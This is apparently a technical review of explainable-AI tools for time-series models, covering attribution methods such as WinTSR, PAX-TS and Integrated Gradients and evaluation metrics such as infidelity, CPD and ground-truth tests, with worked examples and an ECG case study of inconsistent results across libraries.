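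Islam and Fox tested WinTSR against ten other methods on five forecasting networks. The networks used 96 hours of data to forecast electricity consumption or road traffic for the next 24. To check an explanation, they hid the 5 to 15% of readings with the highest scores, which should change the forecast a lot. They then kept only those readings, which should change it little. These are some of the results for the transformer on the electricity data:

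| Method | Change with top readings hidden (higher is better) | Change with only top readings kept (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| WinTSR | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| Feature Ablation | 10.7 | 16.3 |
| TSR | 7.7 | 16.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16.1 | 24.8 |
| DynaMask | 3.9 | 20.5 |

WinTSR had the best average rank on both datasets. Feature Ablation, which is essentially WinTSR without the time score, came second, so the time score brings a modest gain. DynaMask came last on both, and ExtremalMask also did poorly, despite its good results on intensive-care data in its inventor's tests. The check favours WinTSR and Feature Ablation over methods that work differently, because it hides readings and measures the change in the forecast, as those two methods do to compute their scores.

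The published results also come from different settings than tslens's defaults. Islam and Fox replaced hidden readings with random values, while tslens uses zeros unless the user chooses otherwise. The normalisation in tslens has also changed, so users need the `legacy_normalize` setting to reproduce the paper's numbers.

### xeries: one method for many series

Companies often train one model on many series, such as the sales of every shop in a chain, and xeries explains the forecasts of such models. Its only working method, permutation importance, shuffles the values of one input across all examples and measures how much the forecast error grows.

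Ordinary shuffling fails when the series differ in size. If one shop sells about 10 items a day and another about 1,000, shuffling yesterday's sales can give the small shop a value of 1,000, and the error becomes enormous mainly because the shops differ in size. xeries therefore shuffles only within groups of similar examples. A decision tree finds the groups, or the user defines them, such as urban and suburban shops.

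The result is one importance value for each input, such as yesterday's sales, over the whole dataset, so it cannot explain why the forecast for next Friday is high. In the documented example, xeries computes importance on the training data, where a model that has memorised noise can seem to depend on inputs that don't help it predict new data.

The example's forecaster predicts one step at a time, feeding each prediction back in to reach the next. xeries scores only the one-step prediction, which avoids the problem of many outputs but doesn't show how an input's effect builds up or fades over later steps.

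The library's description is easy to misread. PyPI's *xeries* page for version 0.2.1, from April 2026, lists SHAP, feature dropping and causal analysis as existing features at the top, but as planned ones further down. An earlier description, PyPI's *Conditional Feature Importance for Multi-Time Series Forecasting*, included sample code for all three and for a dashboard.

### PAX-TS: asking about a property of the forecast

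A manager is more likely to ask why tomorrow's peak is so high than to ask about output 93. *PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) presents a method built around questions like the first. The method works with any forecasting model, but it comes with research code rather than as a packaged library.

It changes the input slightly and measures the effect on a chosen property of the forecast, such as its maximum, mean, trend or value at one step:

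$$r = \frac{\pi(\hat{y}') - \pi(\hat{y})}{\Delta}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the original forecast, $\hat{y}'$ is the forecast after the change, $\pi$ extracts the property, and $\Delta$ is the distance between the original and altered inputs. If a change of size 2 raises the peak by 3, the ratio is 1.5. PAX-TS averages the ratio over several small increases and decreases, reversing the sign for decreases.

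The changes are local and smooth. With the paper's settings, raising one reading by 10% also raises its neighbours by up to 7.8% and the next readings out by up to 3.7%. This avoids the abrupt one-step changes of ordinary occlusion, but it spreads some of an important reading's score to the two steps on each side, which is a lot in the paper's 20-step windows. The formula also assumes positive readings, so users need to apply it before they scale a series to a mean of zero.

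PAX-TS lets the user move between three levels of detail. At the coarsest level, it changes one channel at a time and reports how strongly that channel affects every other channel. At the next level, a heatmap shows how each past step affects each future step. At the finest level, it scores each past step by its effect on one property of the forecast, such as the peak. On seven channels of data from an electricity transformer station, a network called iTransformer relied more on channel 5 than on channel 0's own past to forecast channel 0. These links are absolute effects averaged over all steps, so they don't show whether an effect is positive or negative, or when it occurs. They also describe the model, and the paper gives no independent evidence that the link between channels 5 and 0 exists in the data.

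Kreuzer and colleagues ran six forecasting models and a naive forecast on ten datasets. They sorted the models' heatmaps into six patterns and compared the errors. An error of 1 matches the naive forecast:

| Pattern in the heatmap | Cases | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of positive and negative effects | 5 | 0.29 |
| Diagonals across the whole window | 12 | 0.42 |
| Diagonals in the last season only | 6 | 0.46 |
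| Other | 5 | 0.71 |
| Only the last reading matters | 24 | 0.96 |
| All effects positive or all negative | 8 | 0.97 |

Diagonals mean the model uses values from a fixed number of steps back, such as one year. On monthly rainfall, five of the six models had this pattern. The sixth, SegRNN, relied on the last reading and had the largest error. This is mild evidence that the explanations are faithful, since a model that relies on the last reading should perform much like a naive forecast that repeats it.

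The evidence that these patterns indicate performance is weaker than it appears in the table. Four of the five cases in the best group come from one dataset, and all six cases of "last season only" come from another, so the averages may reflect how easy each dataset is to forecast. On exchange rates, the only model with diagonals had the largest error.

PAX-TS needs little computation for short windows. With six sizes of change, scoring 20 steps takes 120 model runs on altered inputs, while ShapTime, a competing method based on Shapley values, needs about a million runs if it scores the same steps one by one. For the example of 672 inputs, PAX-TS would need 4,032 runs to fill the whole table. The time depends mostly on the model. Running all the datasets took about one second with iTransformer and 23 minutes with TimesFM, a large pre-trained model. Kreuzer and colleagues compare the explanations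 with those of ShapTime and another competing method, TS-MULE, on only one example, for which the correct explanation is unknown.

### Maintained software and tested explanations

Darts and NeuralForecast are established software with many contributors. In *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*, Dai, Bader and Gysi (2026), who help develop Darts, describe it as widely used. The Darts changelog lists six releases between February and May 2026 and an automated test suite. NeuralForecast has 740 commits by 22 people, according to Ecosyste.ms, but its explanation feature is still in beta.

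The specialised tools have far fewer contributors. tslens and xeries each have one named author, and KnowIt has three listed contributors. KnowIt's repository record, which may be out of date, shows nine stars, no releases and no installable package. xeries has automated tests, but such tests check that the code runs as intended, not that an explanation matches the model.

Hertel and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on forecasts. They generated a series from known daily, weekly and yearly patterns, trained models on it and compared the explanations with the correct importance of each input. They also tested their own model, SHAPformer, which trains with parts of its input missing so that it needs no filler values later:

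| Method | Average error in importance (percentage points) | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | 1.6 | 22 seconds |
| WindowSHAP (groups of readings) | 5.4 | 8 seconds |
| Permutation SHAP | 8.0 | 19 minutes |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer's own values | 8.0 | 0.01 seconds |
| KernelSHAP | 11.1 | 4 minutes |

These results matter for Darts, which uses permutation SHAP for PyTorch models and displays the Temporal Fusion Transformer's own values. They also support grouping, which made SHAP faster and more accurate. Permutation SHAP is slow because it scores every reading separately. Explaining a one-week forecast of electricity load with 2,184 inputs takes 4,368,000 model runs, using ten random orders in both directions and 100 filler samples.

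The comparison has the same weakness as time_interpret's Hawkes dataset, because the correct answers describe how the data were generated rather than what a network learned. SHAPformer also cannot explain an existing model, since the user has to train it as a replacement. Hertel and colleagues have published the dataset with its correct explanations, so other developers can run the same test on their tools. KnowIt's developers plan to add a test bench for artificial data.

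## Quantus and XTSC-Bench: testing whether explanations are right

Developers have two main ways to test an attribution. The first is to compare it with ground truth. They plant a signal at known places in artificial data, train a model on the data and check whether the highest scores fall on those places. The second is a removal test, in which they overwrite the highest-scoring readings with a filler value and measure how much the model's output changes. A large change suggests that the readings mattered. Unlike the ground-truth test, the removal test doesn't need specially made data, so it works on any recording.

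Both tests can go wrong even on the three-step series $(2, 1, 3)$. Suppose its designer planted a signal in the first and third steps, but the trained model, $F = x_1 x_3 + x_2$, also uses the second. The Integrated Gradients scores of $(3, 1, 3)$ describe this model correctly, but a ground-truth test counts the second step's score of 1 as an error. In a removal test, setting the first step to zero lowers the output from 7 to 1. Setting the third to zero as well changes nothing because the product is already zero, so the third step wrongly looks irrelevant.

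Inspecting a heatmap is a worse way to check an explanation than either test. In their review, *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that when a heatmap looks wrong, people cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. A bad explanation can also produce a heatmap that looks right and makes a flawed model seem sensible. They sort the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and find no consensus on which to use.

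### Quantus

Quantus is an open-source Python library that scores explanations. It can also produce them, by calling Captum and similar libraries, but that is a convenience. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Quantus*, explain that they wrote it because researchers kept inventing their own tests, with different settings and sometimes contradictory results. The library works with PyTorch and TensorFlow and sorts its metrics into six families:

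| Family | What it measures | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether inputs with higher scores affect the output more | Higher |
| Robustness | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | Lower |
| Localisation | How much of the attribution falls in a known region | Higher |
| Complexity | How many inputs share the attribution | Lower |
| Randomisation | How much the explanation changes when the model's weights or the data labels become random | Higher |
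| Axiomatic | Whether the explanation has certain mathematical properties, such as completeness | Higher |

Removal tests belong to the faithfulness family and ground-truth tests to the localisation family. Good scores in robustness and complexity are weak evidence that an explanation is right. For example, a method that attributed every prediction to the first reading of the ECG would be perfectly stable and simple, but it would fail the randomisation tests. These tests replace the model's weights with random numbers and check whether the heatmap changes. If it stays the same, it can't reflect anything the model learned.

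Running a test takes two commands:

```python
test = quantus.PixelFlipping(perturb_baseline="mean")
scores = test(model=model, x_batch=x, y_batch=labels,
              a_batch=attributions)
```

The first command sets the metric and the filler. The second applies the metric to a batch of inputs and their attributions, which can come from any library. Pixel flipping computes the first of PnPXAI's two perturbation curves, removing inputs from highest score to lowest.

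The name and many of the defaults come from image research. Other options for the filler include "black" and "white", which have no obvious meaning for a heart recording. The Quantus documentation lists the kinds of data that each metric supports. The infidelity metric supports only images because it hides square patches.

Hedström and colleagues warn that results can depend heavily on such settings. They show on images that the filler in a faithfulness test affects how methods rank, and the library prints warnings so that users think about their choices. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, version 0.3.0 added a time series tutorial. Version 0.6.0, from mid-2025, sped up several faithfulness metrics by processing inputs in batches.

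### Infidelity, and four values for one explanation

Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi(f, x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\Phi$ is the explanation and $I$ is a random change that the test subtracts from the input $x$. The first term is the fall in output that the explanation predicts, and the second is the actual fall. The metric averages the squared difference over many changes, so a lower score is better.

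Integrated Gradients scores already include each reading's distance from the baseline. For them, the predicted fall is simply the sum of the hidden readings' scores. In the three-step example, hiding readings with zeros gives:

| Hidden | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| All three | 7 | 7 | 0 |

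For the same model and explanation, infidelity is 6 when the test hides one reading at a time (the average of the first three rows) and 0 when it always hides every reading.

Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, measured how much this matters in practice. They took one handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and explained a network's answer with Integrated Gradients, Saliency and GradientShap, a relative of Integrated Gradients that samples its baselines. They then computed infidelity with the original research code and with three libraries, using default settings throughout:

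| Code | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

All four agree on the ranking, with Integrated Gradients best and Saliency worst, but the values and the gaps between them differ widely. In Quantus, Saliency's infidelity is 216 times that of Integrated Gradients, while in Captum it is only 1.3 times. A reader would reject Saliency based on the Quantus row but might consider all three methods roughly equal based on the Captum row. The agreement on ranking is reassuring but rests on a single image.

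Le and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the different default perturbations. In the current code, Quantus covers parts of the picture with black squares 4 pixels wide. InterpretDL, a library for the PaddlePaddle framework, enlarges the picture and covers parts of it with grey squares, the largest of which span more than half its width. Captum's *Metrics* page shows no default, since the user has to supply a function that alters the input. The Captum row therefore depends on a choice that the paper doesn't describe.

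Rescaling is probably a second cause. InterpretDL multiplies each explanation by the factor that makes its predictions fit best. Its developers found this step in the original code but not in the paper that introduced infidelity. Captum has a similar option, which is off by default. In the three-step example, the best factor for single readings is 37/19, or about 1.95, and it cuts the infidelity from 6 to 0.32. This fits the experiment, where the two versions with rescaling gave values below 14 and the other two gave thousands. The libraries may have changed since 2023, so rescaling is a likely cause but not a certain one.

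An infidelity value therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the library, its version and the settings. Le and colleagues advise comparing methods only within one library. The same metric can also have different names, such as "Avg-Sensitivity" in Quantus and "Sensitivity" in Captum.

### XTSC-Bench: Quantus metrics for time series

XTSC-Bench connects the metrics in Quantus to the explanation methods in TSInterpret. Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) built it because each new explanation method for time series was tested with its own choice of datasets, metrics and competing methods. It supplies 60 artificial datasets with one channel and 60 with several, all with 50 time steps and following the designs of Ismail and colleagues. It also includes a trained convolutional network and a small trained LSTM for each dataset.

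XTSC-Bench solves the filler problem by using artificial data. It refills hidden readings from the random process that generated the series, as Ismail and colleagues did. This is impossible with a real recording, so the user has to supply a filler or accept a uniform default.

Two of its metrics use the ground truth. If the planted signal covers $K$ cells, relevance rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest scores that fall on it. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on it. With the signal in steps 1 and 3, the scores $(3, 1, 3)$ have a rank accuracy of 1 and a mass accuracy of 6/7, or 0.86. The printed formula for mass accuracy adds signed scores, which can give an impossible share. For $(0, -1, 2)$, the attribution on the signal is 2 and the total is 1, so the share is 200%. Taking absolute values first prevents this.

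The removal test is faithfulness correlation. It hides random sets of readings and correlates the sum of their scores with the fall in output. The three-step example shows how much the size of the sets matters when zeros are the filler:

| Readings hidden | Sums of scores | Falls in output | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 3, 1, 3 | 6, 1, 6 | 1 |
| Two at a time (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) | 4, 6, 4 | 7, 6, 7 | −1 |

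The same explanation gets the best possible score in one version and the worst possible in the other. Hiding either factor removes the whole product, so hiding both does no further damage, even though their scores add up to more than either score alone. Real series have thousands of readings, so the scores won't reverse this completely, but many of those readings matter only in combination.

XTSC-Bench also measures robustness and complexity. For robustness, it computes the average and the largest change in the explanation after a small change to the input. Complexity is the entropy $-\sum_i P_i \ln P_i$, where $P_i$ is each reading's share of the total attribution. It is 0 if one reading has all the attribution. For the attributions $(3, 1, 3)$ it is 1.00, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three readings.

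Höllig and colleagues tested eleven methods, using only networks with an accuracy above 90%. Nine were attribution methods: Saliency, GradientShap, SmoothGrad and occlusion, each with and without Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), plus LEFTIST. The other two were the counterfactual methods TSEvo and Native Guide. LEFTIST and Native Guide accept only one channel, so the group left them out of the tests with several. These were the main findings:

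- The methods that ran on both kinds of series located the planted signal less well with several channels than with one.
- Rank accuracy was higher than mass accuracy on average. The methods put the right readings near the top but also spread a lot of attribution over the others.
- TSR made explanations slightly simpler. It slightly lowered rank accuracy, and its effect on mass accuracy varied from method to method.
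- Most methods were about equally faithful. LEFTIST was the least faithful, which the group blames on its simplified copy of the model.
- No method designed for time series clearly beat plain derivatives or plain occlusion.

The result for TSR matters because the earlier evidence in its favour came from its inventors, who used the same designs. It does not refute their findings, because Höllig and colleagues average over all datasets and both kinds of network, so a method that helps on one network and hurts on the other would look neutral. The benchmark has not been widely adopted. It was last updated in October 2023, and Peter and colleagues counted four stars on GitHub.

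### Why removal tests mislead on time series

When a test hides some readings in a time series, neighbouring readings can supply the same information. Suppose a model raises an alarm if any reading in the last minute exceeds 100, and the pressure in a pipe stays at 110 for ten readings in a row. Hiding nine of the ten leaves the alarm on, so until the test hides the tenth, a correct explanation scores no better than one that marks nine irrelevant readings. Peter and colleagues observe that some metrics assume each input matters independently of the rest, which is rarely true of a time series.

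Both neighbour averages and zeros have drawbacks as fillers. Averaging the neighbours leaves a wave sampled 500 times a second almost intact, so the test removes very little information. Zeros do remove the information, but they cut notches that make the series unlike the training data, and the output may change because of the notches themselves. These notches are deepest where the signal is far from zero, so an explanation that only marks the peaks can score well whatever the model relies on.

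A filler can also push the output towards one class. Suppose a network classifies flat recordings as healthy. Overwriting readings with zeros flattens a recording, so it changes the output a lot for a sick patient but hardly at all for a healthy one. The test would then score the method's explanations high for sick patients and low for healthy ones. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, cites such systematic differences between classes as a reason not to rely on removal tests alone.

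Hiding whole waves instead of scattered readings would ease the first problem, and more realistic replacement values would ease the others. Each remedy adds a choice that can change the scores, so a careful report would show results for several options.

### Opposite effects that cancel out

*TIMING* identifies a different flaw in most removal tests. They hide all the top readings at once and compare the output before and after, so if some readings raise the output and others lower it, their effects cancel.

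Suppose a model returns $5a - 5b + c + d$ and all four readings equal 1, so the output is 2. Method A correctly ranks $a$ and $b$ highest, and hiding both leaves the output at 2. Method B wrongly ranks $c$ and $d$ highest, but hiding both lowers the output to 0, so B scores better on the test.

The proposed replacement, Cumulative Prediction Difference (CPD), hides the readings one by one and adds up the size of every change:

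$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\big\|_1$$

where $F$ returns the probabilities of all classes and $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the series without the $k$ readings that have the largest absolute scores. For method A, the output goes from 2 to −3 and back to 2, a total change of 10. For method B, it goes from 2 to 1 to 0, a total of 2. A companion metric, Cumulative Prediction Preservation, starts with the lowest scores, so a small total is good.

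The paper tests this on a network that predicts death in hospital from the MIMIC-III intensive-care records. ContraLSP in the table is a mask method that learns its replacements by contrasting examples:

| Method | Predictions unchanged after hiding 10% at once (lower is better) | CPD over 50 readings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, sorted by signed score | 85.5% | 0.248 |
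| Integrated Gradients, sorted by absolute score | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| ExtremalMask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

The first two rows contain the same Integrated Gradients attributions. Sorting them by sign, so that the test hides only readings that support the prediction, moves Integrated Gradients from behind ExtremalMask to well ahead of it. This is strong evidence that the usual test measures something other than the quality of the attributions, and it suggests that papers on newer methods have underrated Integrated Gradients.

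The paper also points out that a correct explanation can score poorly on tests that measure how far the model's accuracy falls. If the model relies on a misleading reading, removing that reading can make the model more accurate.

TIMING, the paper's own method, modifies Integrated Gradients. It holds random stretches of the series at their real values while the rest rises from zero, then averages the results. In the three-step example, $x_1$ scores 3 if $x_3$ also starts from zero, and 6 if $x_3$ stays at 3. If each case occurs half the time, the average scores are $(4.5, 1, 4.5)$. These sum to 10, while the output is 7, because TIMING does not preserve completeness.

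The method's advantage is less convincing than the paper's criticism. Across six real datasets with zeros as the filler, its CPD beats the runner-up by 1% to 110%. On the hospital data, its reported lead over Integrated Gradients is 0.024, and each figure has a standard error of 0.021. CPD also still overwrites single readings with zeros or averages, so it has the same problems as other removal tests. The paper also warns that a method could inflate its CPD by alternating positive and negative readings, which makes the output swing.

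### Mask information and mask entropy

Of all the metrics that Peter and colleagues found, only mask information and mask entropy were designed for time series. Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced them along with DynaMask, and time_interpret includes both. They need ground truth. If $A$ is the set of readings that carry the signal and $m_{t,i}$ is the score of channel $i$ at step $t$, between 0 and 1, then

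$$I_M(A) = -\sum_{(t,i)\in A}\ln(1 - m_{t,i})$$

$$S_M(A) = \sum_{(t,i)\in A} h(m_{t,i}), \qquad h(p) = p\,\ln\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$$

Information $I_M$ rises as the scores in $A$ approach 1, so higher is better. Entropy $S_M$ is largest for scores of 0.5 and falls towards zero as they approach 0 or 1, so lower is better.

Suppose two readings carry the signal and a mask gives them 0.9 and 0.5. The information is $-\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 = 2.30 + 0.69 = 3.00$, rounded. The entropy is 0.33 for the first reading and 0.69 for the second, 1.02 in total. Other masks compare as follows:

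| Scores of the two readings | Information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 4.61 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last mask misses the signal completely but has perfect entropy, so entropy is useful only alongside information. Neither metric includes readings outside $A$. A mask that gives 0.9 to every reading in the series scores as well as the first row, so a tester also needs to measure precision. Both metrics also suit methods like DynaMask that push scores towards 0 or 1. Although the metrics are meant for time series, shuffling the time steps would leave both results unchanged.

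### xaitimesynth: planting patterns on purpose

Each research group that wants ground truth tends to write its own generator of artificial series. Baer, at Eindhoven University of Technology, released xaitimesynth in March 2026 to replace this repeated work. The package adds a feature to a background and records where the feature is:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
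| Feature | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Series | 0.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Ground truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The user chooses a background, such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal pattern, and a feature for each class, such as a peak or a trough. The position of a feature can be fixed or vary between series, and in multichannel data the features may or may not line up across channels. Baer's example has 100 steps of noise, with a smooth pulse in one class and a burst of oscillation in the other. The user trains a model on the data, explains it with any library and passes the scores back. The package then computes eight measures of overlap between the scores and the features, including rank and mass accuracy. It contains no explanation methods or removal tests.

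A ground-truth test assumes that the model relies on the planted feature. Baer argues that an accurate model probably does if nothing else separates the classes. However, other differences between the classes can arise by accident, for example through rescaling. The published example converts the data to a mean of zero. If the package does this for each series separately, a pulse of height 3 over three of ten steps raises the mean by 0.9, so the background drops by 0.9. An oscillation averages out to zero and leaves the background unchanged. A model could then tell the classes apart from the background alone, and an explanation that highlighted the background would be correct but score badly. Users can check for this by training a second model on the background with the feature window cut out. If that model does better than chance, the background also contains information about the class.

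Success on planted patterns has not been shown to carry over to real recordings. Baer does not test this, and Peter and colleagues say it is unclear how well artificial series represent real ones. A planted pulse has the same shape every time and is independent of its background, whereas a disease can alter a whole heartbeat in several leads, and can do so differently in each patient.

The results in *TIMING* give some reason for doubt. On an artificial dataset called Switch-Feature, ContraLSP found the planted signal with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.85, against 0.93 and 0.43 for TIMING. On the hospital records, however, ContraLSP had the lowest CPD of all 14 methods. Part of this reversal comes from the metric, because CPD also favoured TIMING on the artificial data, though by a much smaller margin (0.208 to 0.158). ContraLSP went from last to first on the hospital records when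 the test hid 20% of the readings at once, changing more predictions than any other method.

Failing this check is more informative than passing it, because a method that cannot find a large pulse in plain noise, even when the model clearly uses that pulse, is unlikely to do better on an ECG. xaitimesynth makes the check easy enough to run before trusting a method with patient data.

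## An ECG test: one method, two libraries, different explanations

Libraries give different infidelity scores because each one alters the input differently. Integrated Gradients should vary far less, because its formula fixes every score once the user has chosen the network, the output to explain, the input and the baseline. Two libraries should therefore differ only by small numerical errors. In August 2026, however, Peter and colleagues ran the method on heart recordings through two libraries and got very different explanations.

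### Two explanations of the same heartbeat

The group trained a convolutional network to tell right bundle branch block from a healthy heart. The 3,316 recordings came from PTB-XL, a large public ECG collection, and half of them showed the condition. The network took all 12 leads as input, at full length and without preprocessing, and classified 96.98% of the test recordings correctly.

The group explained the model's answers with Integrated Gradients in TSInterpret, which runs Captum's code, and in SIGN-XAI-2, which runs Zennit's. Both used a baseline of zeros and 50 points along the path from the baseline to the input. Right bundle branch block typically produces an M shape in lead V1. For the recording that the paper shows, only the Zennit version gave the M high scores.

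A single recording could be a fluke, so the group compared the two versions on 443:

| Measure | Result | If the versions agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation | −0.14 | 1 |
| Median rank correlation | −0.17 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the correlation | 0.11 | 0 |
| Recordings with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 | 443 |
| Mean overlap of the top 5% of points | 0.26 | 1 |

The rank correlation compares how the two versions order the readings. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. The overlap is the number of readings in both top lists divided by the number in either. An overlap of 0.26 means that about 41% of one version's top readings are also among the other's. Two random lists would share 5% of their readings, an overlap of about 0.03. The versions therefore agree on the strongest readings far more often than they would by chance, although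 their overall rankings are slightly opposed.

The number 443 doesn't match the rest of the description. The group says it kept 10% of the recordings for testing, which would be about 332. The accuracy of 96.98% fits the smaller number, since it equals 321 correct answers out of 331, and no whole number of correct answers out of 443 gives that percentage. The group probably measured accuracy on one set of recordings and compared explanations on another. This hardly weakens the finding, because both libraries explained the same network on the same recordings, but anyone repeating the test would need to know which recordings to use.

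Four other methods gave identical explanations across libraries once the settings matched: Saliency, Occlusion, Feature Ablation and Deconvolution. Only Saliency and Occlusion are available in both TSInterpret and SIGN-XAI-2, so the group must have compared the other two in different pairs of libraries.

### What could have gone wrong

Peter and colleagues don't identify the cause, but it is unlikely to be numerical error. Libraries approximate the same integral using different points. Captum uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature by default, while the *Integrated Gradients* page for Xplique, a TensorFlow library, describes the trapezoidal rule. For the three-step series $(2, 1, 3)$ and the model $F = x_1 x_3 + x_2$, the exact scores are $(3, 1, 3)$, and 50 evenly spaced points give $(3.06, 1, 3.06)$. An error of that size would not turn a rank correlation of 1 into −0.14.

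Other mistakes would leave distinctive traces in the two measures:

| Difference between the versions | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Small numerical errors | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| One version stretches its scores to a fixed range | 1 | 1 |
| One version explains the opposite class | −1 | 0 |
| One version puts the scores in the wrong places | About 0 | About 0.03 |
| One version drops the minus signs | About 0 | About 0.33 |
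| Measured | −0.14 | 0.26 |

The third row assumes that the outputs for the two classes mirror each other, as two probabilities that sum to 1 do. If the libraries had explained opposite classes on only some recordings, the correlations would have split between 1 and −1, but they barely vary. The fourth row covers errors such as mixing up time steps and leads, which would have destroyed the overlap.

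The fifth row, which assumes that positive and negative scores are equally common and equally large, comes closest. Under that assumption, the top 5% by absolute value is the 2.5% most positive and the 2.5% most negative readings. Only the positive half is also in the top 5% by signed score. The two sets therefore share 2.5% of the readings out of the 7.5% they cover together, an overlap of one third. If the strongest scores were negative slightly more often than positive, both measures would fall, as they do in the experiment.

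TSInterpret could plausibly lose the signs of its scores. The library normalises these scores by default, and its plotting function can normalise them again, according to the *TSR* page of FZI Forschungszentrum Informatik's TSInterpret documentation. The page does not define the normalisation. Rescaling the scores to a fixed range would preserve their order, but taking absolute values first would remove the signs and change the order.

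Temporal Saliency Rescaling would have a similar effect, because it replaces the signed scores with values from 0 to 1. The example on TSInterpret's PyPI page runs Integrated Gradients with this rescaling switched on, so a user who copies it gets rescaled scores instead of plain Integrated Gradients scores.

Captum's code for Integrated Gradients keeps the signs, but its code for Saliency returns absolute values by default. Someone matching the Saliency settings of two libraries would therefore probably take absolute values in both, so a hidden loss of signs would cause no disagreement. They would have no reason to take absolute values for Integrated Gradients.

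This explanation has two problems. If TSInterpret drops signs for every method, the Occlusion results should also have differed between the libraries, unless the group tested Occlusion in other libraries or turned the normalisation off. Dropping signs also doesn't easily explain why the M disappeared in the Captum version, since a strong positive score stays strong. It could look faint only if stronger negative scores elsewhere dominated the colour scale.

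The error could also lie on the Zennit side, in the choice of output. Captum's user gives the number of the class to explain. In Zennit, the user supplies weights for the outputs, and by default each output is weighted by its own value. In a two-class network with probabilities $p$ and $1 - p$, the weighted derivative is

$$p\,\nabla p + (1-p)\,\nabla(1-p) = (2p-1)\,\nabla p$$

For plain derivatives at a single point, this multiplies every score by the same number and leaves the ranking for the predicted class unchanged. Integrated Gradients uses many points between the baseline and the recording, and the factor $2p - 1$ changes from point to point. If the model classifies the flat baseline as healthy and the recording as diseased, the factor changes sign partway. This mistake could therefore distort the Integrated Gradients scores without affecting the Saliency ranking. It is easy to avoid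 by passing a target, as the example in the SIGN-XAI2 guide does.

That example also passes a composite, which is Zennit's set of rules for replacing derivatives. With a composite, Zennit's Integrated Gradients averages the replacements instead of the real derivatives, so it is not standard Integrated Gradients. Occlusion would be unaffected because it uses no derivatives, and Saliency would be unaffected if the group ran it without the composite.

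A last possible cause is the multiplication at the end of the formula. By default, Captum multiplies the average derivative by the distance from the baseline, but a setting can turn this off. Without this step, every reading below zero would get a score with the wrong sign. This error would affect only Integrated Gradients, which fits the libraries' agreement on the other methods. But neither library's documentation suggests that it skips the step by default.

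None of these explanations is certain, but running Captum directly on the same network and recording would quickly narrow them down. If Captum's scores matched Zennit's, the fault would lie in how TSInterpret handles Captum's scores or in the settings the group passed to TSInterpret. If they matched TSInterpret's, the next step would be to check the Zennit run.

### Adding up the scores

Completeness offers a way to test each version separately. The scores must sum to the output for the recording minus the output for the baseline. In the three-step example that difference is 7, and most of the suspected errors would show up at once:

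| Version | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3, 1, 3 | 7 |
| 50 evenly spaced points | 3.06, 1, 3.06 | 7.12 |
| Scores stretched to the range 0 to 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| No multiplication by the distance | 1.5, 1, 1 | 3.5 |
| Derivatives weighted by the output | 11, 2.5, 11 | 24.5 |

Dropped minus signs would go unnoticed here because no score is negative. If the baseline is the average of the series, the correct scores are $(0, -1, 2)$, which sum to 1, but they would sum to 3 without the minus sign.

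On an ECG, the user has to turn off all normalisation, add up the scores for all leads and time steps, and compare the total with the difference between the network's outputs for the recording and the baseline. Captum makes this comparison if the user asks for the convergence delta, which is off by default. Zennit returns the network's output for the recording along with the scores. Its documentation describes the baseline as an input with an output of zero, but a flat ECG may not produce zero, so the user should compute the baseline's output separately.

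A wrong sum reveals an error, but incorrect scores can still have the correct sum. For example, $(1, 3, 3)$ also sums to 7. Testing on a simple linear model catches this kind of error, because with a zero baseline each correct score is the weight times the reading. For $F = 2x_1 - x_2 + 4x_3$ and the same series, every library should return $(4, -1, 12)$, and one that mixes up positions or drops signs would fail.

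Peter and colleagues report no sums, so their test can't show which version is correct. Both could be wrong.

### Why the M shape does not settle the matter

The Zennit version highlights the M, which a cardiologist would look at and which the group calls the expected pattern, but this doesn't show that it explains the network more faithfully. Cardiologists' criteria describe how people recognise the condition, and the network may have learned something else, such as a feature of lead V6 or a difference in how the recordings were made. If so, a faithful explanation would not highlight the M.

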